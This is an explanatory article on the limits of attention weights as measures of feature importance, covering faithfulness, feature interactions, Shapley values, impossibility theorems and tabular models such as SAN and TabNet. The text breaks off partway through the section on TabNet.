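# Limits of single attention weights as explanations of feature importance in neural networks

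## What is an attention weight, and what would make it an explanation?

In machine learning, an attention weight is a non-negative number by which a neural network multiplies one item before adding it to others. The weights in each sum add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. Researchers began using attention for machine translation in 2014, and it is now a core part of large language models, many image models and some models for tables of data. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, and people have long treated them as measures of importance, taking the word with the largest weight to be the one that decided the output. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether this reading is right, and for which models. To judge it, we need to know what the weight does inside the network and what an explanation of a prediction would have to get right.

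### From words to weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It works in layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples.

A feature is one input to the model, such as the age or blood pressure column in a table of patients, or a word in a text. Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers then change these vectors. A hidden state is the vector for one position partway through the network, and it usually carries information from other positions too. The encoder is the part of the network that produces hidden states before the attention step.

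Attention weights began as a fix for a practical problem. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one hidden state $h_j$ for every source word instead. For each word $i$ of the translation, their network computes a new average of those states,

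$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j ,$$

where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ comes from a small network that scores how well source position $j$ matches the word about to come out.

Most current models use the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced along with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each position gets three vectors, which the network computes from its hidden state with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the network takes that position's query $q$ and multiplies it, entry by entry, with the key $k_j$ of every position, adding up the products to get one score per position. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, because long vectors would otherwise give very large scores. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score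 and divides by the total, so that every weight is positive and the weights sum to 1. Finally the network multiplies each value vector $v_j$ by its weight and adds the results:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j .$$

Suppose a toy classifier of film reviews receives the three words "film was dull" and has a single query, $q = (1,1,1,1)$. The keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2.

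| | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Score | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Score divided by 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| Attention weight | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Value | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−4, 1) |

The weighted sum of the values is (−2.17, 0.85). The toy model's last layer uses only the first entry, $o_1$, and computes the probability that the review is negative as $1/(1+e^{o_1})$, which is 0.90 here. The attention distribution, the full set of weights for the query, puts two thirds of the weight on "dull".

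Real transformers repeat this computation many times. The encoder in Vaswani and colleagues' model has six layers, each with eight attention heads. The heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights, and another matrix mixes their outputs. Each position has its own query, so a 20-token sentence produces 6 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 19,200 attention weights in the encoder alone, 960 of them on any given token. From the second layer on, the weights multiply vectors that already mix several tokens. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes in a footnote that the input to an attention layer is not necessarily the input to the model.

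### How the weights came to stand for importance

Attention weights have been interpreted as measures of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance of the annotation", their term for a hidden state of the encoder. They plotted the weights as grids, with English source words along one side and French output words along the other, and used them to see which source positions mattered more for each French word. In one grid, the network translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The strong weight for "zone" falls on "Area", two words ahead, and the weights then move back through the English phrase. Anyone who knows both languages can check whether the weights match each French word to the English word it translates. They mostly did, which made it persuasive to interpret them as measures of importance.

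*Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) applied the idea to images a year later. Its network writes a caption word by word with attention over the picture, and the paper lists the ability to visualize what the model "sees" among the benefits. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a network to predict heart failure from the records of 263,683 patients, and took the visits with the largest weights as the ones that contributed to a prediction. But they wrote that the weight alone identifies which visit is influential "but not why". To score a single diagnosis or drug, they multiplied the visit's attention weight by a second set of learned weights, the vector representing it, the output layer and the input value.

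Later papers tended to drop this kind of caution when they cited earlier work. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks where the model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quoted the sentence as the common view of the field but left out the restriction. They also stated the assumption behind this view, that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested it, and their experiments found that attention weights can diverge from other measures of importance.

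Attention weights are also convenient, because the model computes them with every prediction and softmax makes them look like shares of a whole. Researchers still use them as measures of importance, especially for tabular data. *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (2024) aims to use attention weights as "aliases for features' importance". *RocketStack* (2025) keeps only the features in the top quarter by weight. It reads the weights as "feature relevance probabilities", citing as one reason that they are non-negative and sum to one. But softmax gives any list of scores these properties, even random ones, so they are not evidence that a weight measures relevance.

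### Three numbers under one name

"The attention weight of a feature" can mean at least three different quantities, and papers do not always make clear which one they report.

It can be one weight per feature for a whole dataset. Škrlj, Džeroski and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks*, trained a network for tables in which each of $k$ heads has a square matrix of parameters $W$, with a row and a column for every feature. After training they take the diagonal of each matrix, apply softmax and average over the heads:

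$$R_G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=1}^{k} \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{diag}(W^h)\big).$$

This formula doesn't take the individual patient or customer into account, so if age gets a weight of 0.3, it gets 0.3 for everybody. Other methods also aim to judge features across the whole dataset. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022) picks features in several rounds, using the attention weights in each round as a proxy for importance.

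An attention model can also give each feature a separate weight for each case. The same network of Škrlj and colleagues also computes $\operatorname{softmax}(W^h x_i + b^h)$, averaged over heads, where $x_i$ is one row of the table, so the weights can change from row to row. The text classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied also have per-case weights, with each token in a text such as "film was dull" getting its own weight. Averaging these weights over cases gives one weight per feature for the whole dataset, and *AFS* (2019), a method for choosing features, ranks them this way. Škrlj and colleagues also tried this average, along with a variant that includes only the cases the network predicted correctly.

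In a transformer neither number exists until somebody constructs it, because each feature receives many weights. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) introduced FT-Transformer, which treats each column as a token and adds a summary token from which it makes the prediction. To get importances, it takes the weights that the summary token's query assigns and averages them over all heads and all $L$ layers,

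$$p_i = \frac{1}{n_{\text{heads}} \times L}\sum_{h,l} p_{ihl},$$

and then over all cases $i$. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025) restates the procedure as an average over the whole grid of feature pairs, which is a different object: a table of numbers in place of a list. Either way, the average counts every head and layer equally, whatever effect each one has on the output.

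The distinction matters because a feature can be important locally, to a single prediction, or globally, over a dataset. A weight that is the same for every case can at best indicate global importance.

### Measures of importance

A local measure takes a model and an input and returns one number per feature, usually with a sign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys dozens of these measures, four of which recur in the debate over attention.

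The gradient $\partial \hat{y}/\partial x_t$ is the rate at which the output $\hat{y}$ changes as feature $x_t$ changes. Jain and Wallace use its absolute value and hold the attention weights fixed when computing it.

Leave-one-out deletes a feature and measures the change in the output, $\hat{y}(x) - \hat{y}(x_{-t})$. Li and colleagues used an early form of it, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label after removing a word.

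The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, adds the features one at a time in a random order and asks how much the output changes, on average over all orders, when feature $i$ arrives. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

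An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ subsets, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, so in practice people sample subsets.

LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear one whose coefficients serve as the importance scores.

The toy classifier is small enough that we can work out two of these by hand. We assume that deleting a word does not change the other words' keys and values, and that the probability of "negative" is 0.50 when the input has no words.

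| Word | Attention weight | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.24 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| was | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

"Dull" stands out in all three columns. For "film", the two measures of importance differ by a factor of three. Deleting "film" from the full review barely changes the prediction, because "dull" already determines it, but in orders where "film" is added first, it pushes the model strongly towards "positive". Neither figure is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction is compared with. So a disagreement between an attention weight and one such measure doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

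### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for judging explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and it is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works.

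Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this system because the sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human judgment and user performance as tests of faithfulness. By this standard, the 2014 translation grids, which matched human intuition, were evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Attention also had a reputation as "inherently interpretable" because its weights are part of the network's own computation, but they treat this as a claim that needs testing.

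The usual test is erasure. If an explanation ranks some words highest, then removing those words should change the prediction, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should not. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, turned this into two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out:

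$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the chosen words are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the chosen words are kept and, despite its name, should be low. In the toy example, removing "dull", the top word by attention, lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.19, a comprehensiveness of 0.71. Keeping only "dull" and removing the other two words raises the probability to 0.98, a sufficiency of −0.08. An attention distribution gives every word some weight rather than selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and average the scores. They run the same test on random rankings for comparison.

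Erasure has its own weaknesses. Text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may change partly because the input is strange. The scores also depend only on how the weights rank the words, so weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 get the same score as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 if the ranking is the same. A good score therefore supports using attention to rank words, but is little evidence that the sizes of the weights are meaningful.

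Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful. An explanation only approximates what the model does, so the two will always differ on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They also note that anyone who offers a heat map as an explanation must assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they don't endorse. It may do little harm for "film was dull", but in "film was not dull", what "dull" contributes depends on "not".

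## What does one number per feature leave out?

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as when "not" reverses what "dull" contributes to a review. The toy classifier has a milder interaction even in "film was dull". On its own, "film" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.50 to 0.12, but when "dull" is also present, "film" lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.92, so a single number can't record the word's effect in both cases.

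Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give an example from sentiment analysis in *SPEX*, "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" express praise only together, and hiding "never" changes the model's output from positive to negative. Methods that score each word separately give both a positive score, so a reader might conclude that the model treats "fails" as a compliment.

### Main effects and joint effects

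Statisticians make the idea exact by splitting a function into parts, a technique with the name functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). For a model $f$ with $d$ features,

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x).$$

Here $f_\emptyset$ is the average output. The main effect $f_i(x_i)$ is the average output when feature $i$ has the value $x_i$ and the others vary, minus $f_\emptyset$. The joint effect $f_{ij}$ is the average output when both features have their actual values, minus $f_\emptyset$ and the two main effects. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give the general rule for a set of features $S$:

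$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x),$$

where $X_{-S}$ stands for the features outside $S$, which vary. The features in $S$ interact if $S$ has at least two members and $f_S$ is not zero everywhere. The size of $S$ is the order of the interaction. A function without interactions is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions of one feature each.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues, in *Polyhedron Attention Module*, write a model of people's height as $w_0 + w_1 \cdot \text{gender} + w_2 \cdot \text{age} + w_3 \cdot \text{gender} \times \text{age}$, where gender is 0 for female and 1 for male. Because the last term is a joint effect of gender and age, one more year adds $w_2$ to a girl's predicted height and $w_2 + w_3$ to a boy's. A single number for age has to be one of these values or something in between.

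The split depends on how the other features vary. Fumagalli and colleagues compare three ways to set the absent features: fixing them at a baseline value, drawing them from the data regardless of $x_S$, or drawing them from cases that resemble $x_S$. When features are correlated, the third method produces a joint effect even for a weighted sum of two features, so an apparent interaction can come from the data rather than the model. The features in the two examples below are independent, so this problem does not arise.

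### A product and an average

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or +1. One model outputs their product and another outputs their average.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Product $x_1x_2$ | Average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

At (1, 1) both models output 1. To find the Shapley values there, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest vary. For the product, $v(S)$ is 0 when $S$ is empty or contains one feature, and 1 when it contains both. The feature added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each feature's mean contribution over the two orders is 1/2. For the average, each feature contributes 1/2 in either order. Both models therefore have Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2.

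But the models behave differently around this point. Changing one input changes the product to −1 and the average to 0. Changing both leaves the product at 1 and changes the average to −1. In the functional ANOVA, the product has only the joint effect $x_1x_2$, while the average has only the main effects $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$.

Other scoring methods can't distinguish the product from the average at (1, 1) either, if their scores have to sum to 1 as attention weights do. Both models treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike, and the two features have the same value at that point, so any method that gives interchangeable features equal scores must give each 1/2. Leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1 for the product and 1/2 for the average, but rescaling the scores to sum to 1 removes the difference. Looking at the whole dataset doesn't help either, because the average absolute Shapley value is 1/2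 for each feature in both models.

### A feature that decides one case in ten

We now add a switch, $x_3$, which is independent of $x_1$ and $x_2$. In 90% of cases $x_3 = 0$ and the output equals $x_1$. In the remaining 10%, $x_3 = 1$ and the output equals $x_2$. An attention model can reproduce this exactly by computing its weights from $x_3$. It gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the weights 1 and 0 when $x_3 = 0$, and 0 and 1 when $x_3 = 1$.

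The weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ average 0.9 and 0.1 over the dataset, but no single case has these weights. Suppose that $x_3$ marks patients who take a blood thinner and $x_2$ is the result of a clotting test. Someone reading the averages would rank the clotting test far below $x_1$, although it decides every prediction for patients who take a blood thinner. $x_3$ gets no weight because it sets the weights and isn't a term in the sum, yet flipping it reverses the output whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

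The functional ANOVA of this model is

$$f = \underbrace{0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2}_{\text{main effects}} + \underbrace{(0.1 - x_3)\,x_1 + (x_3 - 0.1)\,x_2}_{\text{joint effects}},$$

so the average weights are the coefficients of the main effects, without the joint effects that involve the switch. Replacing attention weights with Shapley values doesn't restore them. The table compares the two, first for the rare case $x = (1, -1, 1)$, where the output is −1, and then over the whole dataset.

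| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, rare case | 0 | 1 | none |
| Shapley value, rare case | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.90 |
| Average attention weight | 0.90 | 0.10 | none |
| Average absolute Shapley value | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the rare case, changing $x_1$ alone does nothing, so its attention weight of 0 describes it better than its Shapley value of 0.45, which reflects the effect $x_1$ would have had if the switch had been unknown. Shapley values do register the switch, however. Over the dataset, the two methods give $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same scores and rank the switch last.

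Shaninah, Baraka and Mohd Noor (2024), in *Iterative Feature Exclusion Ranking for Deep Tabular Learning*, also argue that in attention models for tables, one weight per feature can miss interactions and how importance changes with context. To address this, they leave out each column in turn, compute attention scores each time and average the results. This may improve the ranking, but the output is still one score per column, so it doesn't show which columns interact.

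### How Shapley values divide a joint effect

What happened to the joint effects follows from a formula in Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. When absent features vary regardless of the present ones, the Shapley value of feature $k$ is

$$\phi_k(x) = f_k(x_k) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{kj}(x_k,x_j) + \dots + \frac{1}{d} f_{1\dots d}(x).$$

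Each feature gets its main effect, half of every pair effect it takes part in, a third of every effect among three features, and so on. In the rare case above, $x_1$ has a main effect of 0.9 and a joint effect of −0.9 with the switch, so it gets 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. The formula is a fair way to divide credit, but nobody can recover the main and joint effects from the total.

A feature's main effect and its share of a joint effect can also cancel. Hiabu and colleagues take $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with both features standardized and a correlation of 0.3 between them. For a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the joint effect is −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0. But $x_1$ still matters for this person, because with $x_2$ at −0.7, each one-unit increase in $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.4.

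Building the model around one score per feature doesn't avoid the problem either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies networks that predict by adding up such scores. It proves that when these networks approximate certain polynomials of correlated features, their scores can't all match the effects of adding features to the input. The calculated lower bound on the total error grows exponentially with the number of features.

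### The impossibility theorems

An attribution can leave out what a user wants to know even when the model has only one feature and there are no interactions between features. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether somebody who sees only the attributions at an input $x$ can work out how the output would change if feature $j$ moved up or down by at most $\delta$. A loan applicant needs to know this to decide which way to change a feature to improve the chance of approval, as does an auditor checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

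Their main theorem has conditions on the method, the data and the model. The method must be complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over a baseline distribution,

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, meets both conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

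The feature must be able to take any value in an interval around $x_j$, and the baseline must put some probability on values in that interval more than $\delta$ away from $x_j$. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near $x_j$ with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last condition.

Suppose the user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls". Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. Then, for any rule that uses only the attributions,

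$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin also achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attributions give no guarantee better than guessing.

In a model with one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at $f(x)$ minus the average output. Two models can have the same output at $x$ even though one is increasing there and the other is decreasing. If we adjust the second model far from $x$ so that the two averages are equal, both models have the same attribution. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a score of zero imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that used Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

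The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks could behave better than specially built counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tried to answer the applicant's and the auditor's questions from the attributions for 20 test examples. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

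The result has exceptions. Most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and for small enough changes an auditor can reliably answer the question from the gradient. For larger changes, the auditor can run the model many times on altered inputs. With ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% effect from a 5% change more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

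The theorem doesn't cover attention weights, because they sum to 1 whatever the model outputs and so are not complete. It is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Attention weights are still no better at answering the applicant's question, because they are never negative and so can't indicate whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

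In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. They prove that SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. Both can become informative under further restrictions.

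*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. If two equally good models rank such a pair in opposite orders, any single ranking used for both must be wrong about one model unless it declares the two features tied. The proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

### Scoring interactions directly

The obvious remedy is to give sets of features their own scores. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, does this by averaging over all sets $S$ of other features. For a pair $i, j$ it is

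$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the effect of adding both features minus the effects of adding each alone. At (1, 1) the index is 1 for the product and 0 for the average, so it distinguishes the two models that had identical Shapley values. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) illustrates a positive score with latitude and longitude, which together fix a position that neither gives alone. A negative score indicates redundancy, where the second feature mostly repeats the first.

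In the rare case of the switch model, the index is −0.9 for $x_1$ with $x_3$, −0.9 for $x_2$ with $x_3$, and 0 for $x_1$ with $x_2$. Adding the main effects, 0.9 for $x_1$ and −0.1 for $x_2$, gives −1, the model's output. Unlike the Shapley values, these terms show that the switch cancels the effect of $x_1$ and adds that of $x_2$.

Scoring interactions takes many more numbers than scoring each feature alone. A set of $n$ features forms $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a table with 20 columns has 190 pairs and a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500. The text also has about 166 million sets of three tokens. Exact interaction scores, like exact Shapley values, require the model's output on every subset of the input, and until recently methods for computing interactions could handle only about 20 features.

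SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, reaches about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter and that those few involve few features. It hides many different sets of words, records the model's output each time, and expresses the output as a sum of Fourier terms,

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

where $S$ is the set of hidden words. Each term adds or subtracts $F(T)$ depending on whether an even or odd number of the words in $T$ are hidden. SPEX chooses the hidden sets according to an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers messages from noisy channels. It can then work out which words belong to each large term without going through all the combinations. With 100 features and interactions of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, whereas there are some 75 million sets of five alone.

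Kang and colleagues measured how well each method predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs, and SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each feature one score. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's top three-sentence interaction contained exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

GPT-4o mini got a version of the trolley problem wrong 92.1% of the time. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP's per-word scores attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle. The joint score gives a more specific hypothesis, though it doesn't prove it.

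In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and others from the same group (2025) needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to produce equally faithful explanations. They observed that interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical: when a set of words has a large joint effect, the smaller set left after removing one word usually does too. In samples from a sentiment task and a captioning task, this held for more than 80% of the smaller sets they checked. They therefore fit boosted decision trees, which build up combinations one feature at a time, to the model's outputs and read the interactions from the trees.

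They also applied the method to attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, treating each head as a feature. The model answered history questions more accurately when they accounted for interactions in choosing which heads to remove than when they scored each head separately. Interactions between heads in the same layer were more important in deeper layers. Both findings count against averaging attention weights over heads as if each head contributed on its own.

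The newest of these methods is ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026). It also fits trees to the model's outputs, but calculates the trees' interaction indices exactly and much faster. Across 54 datasets, its estimates had lower errors than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, and it works with more than 1,000 features. An optional step corrects for the difference between the trees and the model. The correction's statistical noise grows quickly with the order of the interaction, and Thies and colleagues recommend the step mainly for fewer than 30 features. For a long text, the scores therefore usually describe the trees, and their accuracy depends on how well the trees fit the model.

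All these shortcuts depend on the interactions having the right structure. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the interactions it extracted from language models were large, and most were close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which most interactions must be close to zero, including that the network doesn't use interactions above some maximum order. But Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse, and in simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did poorly on interactions that were sparse but not hierarchical. The product $x_1x_2$ is an example of a non-hierarchical interaction, since it has a joint effect but no main effects.

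### When a short ranking is enough

Defenders of single scores can reply that few people want 499,500 numbers. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to take in than single scores. Often the task requires only a short ranking. A user who wants to know which five of 200 columns matter most, for example, has little use for a complete decomposition.

One number per feature can be enough when the task is to discard useless features. Shaninah and colleagues cite a study of neural networks that predict turbulence, in which global scores were a quick and dependable way to find features to drop, although only local analysis gave reliable interpretations. Screening works as long as useful features don't score near zero. A screen that looks only at main effects would discard both features of a product if neither has a main effect. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out,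 so Hiabu and colleagues propose averaging the absolute size of each effect before dividing it among its features. This still gives one number per feature, but the number is zero only if the feature appears in no main or joint effect.

A ranking also helps people decide where to start reading. An analyst with a long document who will check the top sentences anyway loses only a little time if the ranking is wrong. And if the model is close to additive, a ranking leaves out little. In the tests by Butler and colleagues, allowing for interactions made explanations roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than an additive model with one coefficient per feature, so the simpler list was already useful.

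The reply is weaker when somebody intends to act on several features at once. Butler and colleagues found that removing the inputs ProxySPEX picked as most influential changed the output over 20% more than removing those picked by the additive model. The reply fails for the loan applicant, who needs to know which way to move a feature and whether the answer changes if another feature moves too. It also fails for a hospital that wants to know what the model relies on for its patients on blood thinners, because they are one patient in ten and an average over all patients doesn't show this.

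## How do models of tabular data arrive at a single weight per feature?

In a table, a column means the same thing in every row. The fifth column of a patient table might hold blood pressure for every patient, whereas the fifth token of a review can be any word, so an average attention weight for that position means little. Škrlj and colleagues note that this fixed correspondence lets them combine attention weights over many cases. Other models learn one weight per column from the start. The two methods can rank the same columns differently, and they lose different information.

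### Self-Attention Networks

The Self-Attention Network (SAN) of Škrlj and colleagues multiplies each column by its weight for the case, and two ordinary layers turn the resulting vector $z$ into a prediction. With a single head, as in their experiments, the weights are the $\operatorname{softmax}(Wx + b)$ from the first section. The score of column $i$ before the softmax is $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$, so any column can raise or lower the weight of any other. To rank columns for a whole dataset, Škrlj and colleagues prefer, in principle, the softmax of the diagonal of $W$ because it needs no averaging over cases. They assume that a column's relation to itself reflects its importance.

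But the diagonal entry $W_{ii}$ only describes how a column's own value changes its own score. The diagonal ranking leaves out the influence of the other columns, which is in the off-diagonal entries, and the constant part of the score, $b_i$. In the switch model from the last section, $x_3$ decides whether the output equals $x_1$ or $x_2$. A SAN whose later layers simply add up $z$ can reproduce this model with a score of $10 - 20x_3$ for $x_1$, $-10 + 20x_3$ for $x_2$ and a constant −30 for $x_3$. All three diagonal entries are then zero, so the diagonal ranking gives each column 1/3, while averaging over cases gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The difference was less drastic in the published experiments. There, the diagonal ranking was closest to that of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), and averaging over all cases gave very similar results to averaging over correctly predicted cases.

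Škrlj and colleagues claim that SANs identify interactions between features, which sometimes improves predictions. In their main test, they rank the columns with several methods, train a logistic regression on the top $n$ from each ranking, and record its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. On a leukaemia dataset with 7,070 gene-expression columns, the attention ranking beat all the others by more than 15%. It also did well on two other large biological datasets, but less well on some small ones.

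A high score from logistic regression is weak evidence for interactions, because the model adds up one term per column and can't use an interaction unless somebody supplies it as an extra column. The score shows that the ranking found columns that are useful when added together. The leukaemia dataset also has only 77 patients, so each test set in ten-fold cross-validation had seven or eight.

The other evidence is that the SAN rankings were closer to those of ReliefF and random forests, which can register interactions, than to a ranking by mutual information, which scores each column alone. From this, Škrlj and colleagues conclude only that the computation is "possibly non-myopic", meaning that it may take interactions into account, and they leave testing this for further work. Even if it does, a column that matters through an interaction would only rank higher, and the ranking would not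 show which column it interacts with.

*A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* provides better evidence that attention can find the important columns. Removing columns with high attention weights sharply reduced performance, and the weights separated important columns from noise. These results support using the weights to rank columns. But the removal test can't distinguish main effects from joint effects, because removing either factor of a product destroys the whole product.

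### TabNet's masks

*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) chooses columns in several steps. At step $i$ it computes a mask for case $b$, a list of non-negative weights $M_{b,j}[i]$ that sum to 1 over the columns $j$. It computes the mask with sparsemax, which resembles softmax but can give weights of exactly zero. The network multiplies each column by its weight and sends the result through a non-linear block with two outputs. One output, $d_b[i]$, contributes to the prediction, and the other helps to choose the next mask. Columns used in earlier steps get lower scores in later ones, to a degree that the user can set. After the last step, the network replaces the negative entries of each $d_b[i]$ with zero (ReLU), sums the results over the steps and applies a linear layer.

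Each case therefore has as many weights per column as there are steps. To merge them, Arık and Pfister weight each step by the size of its output:

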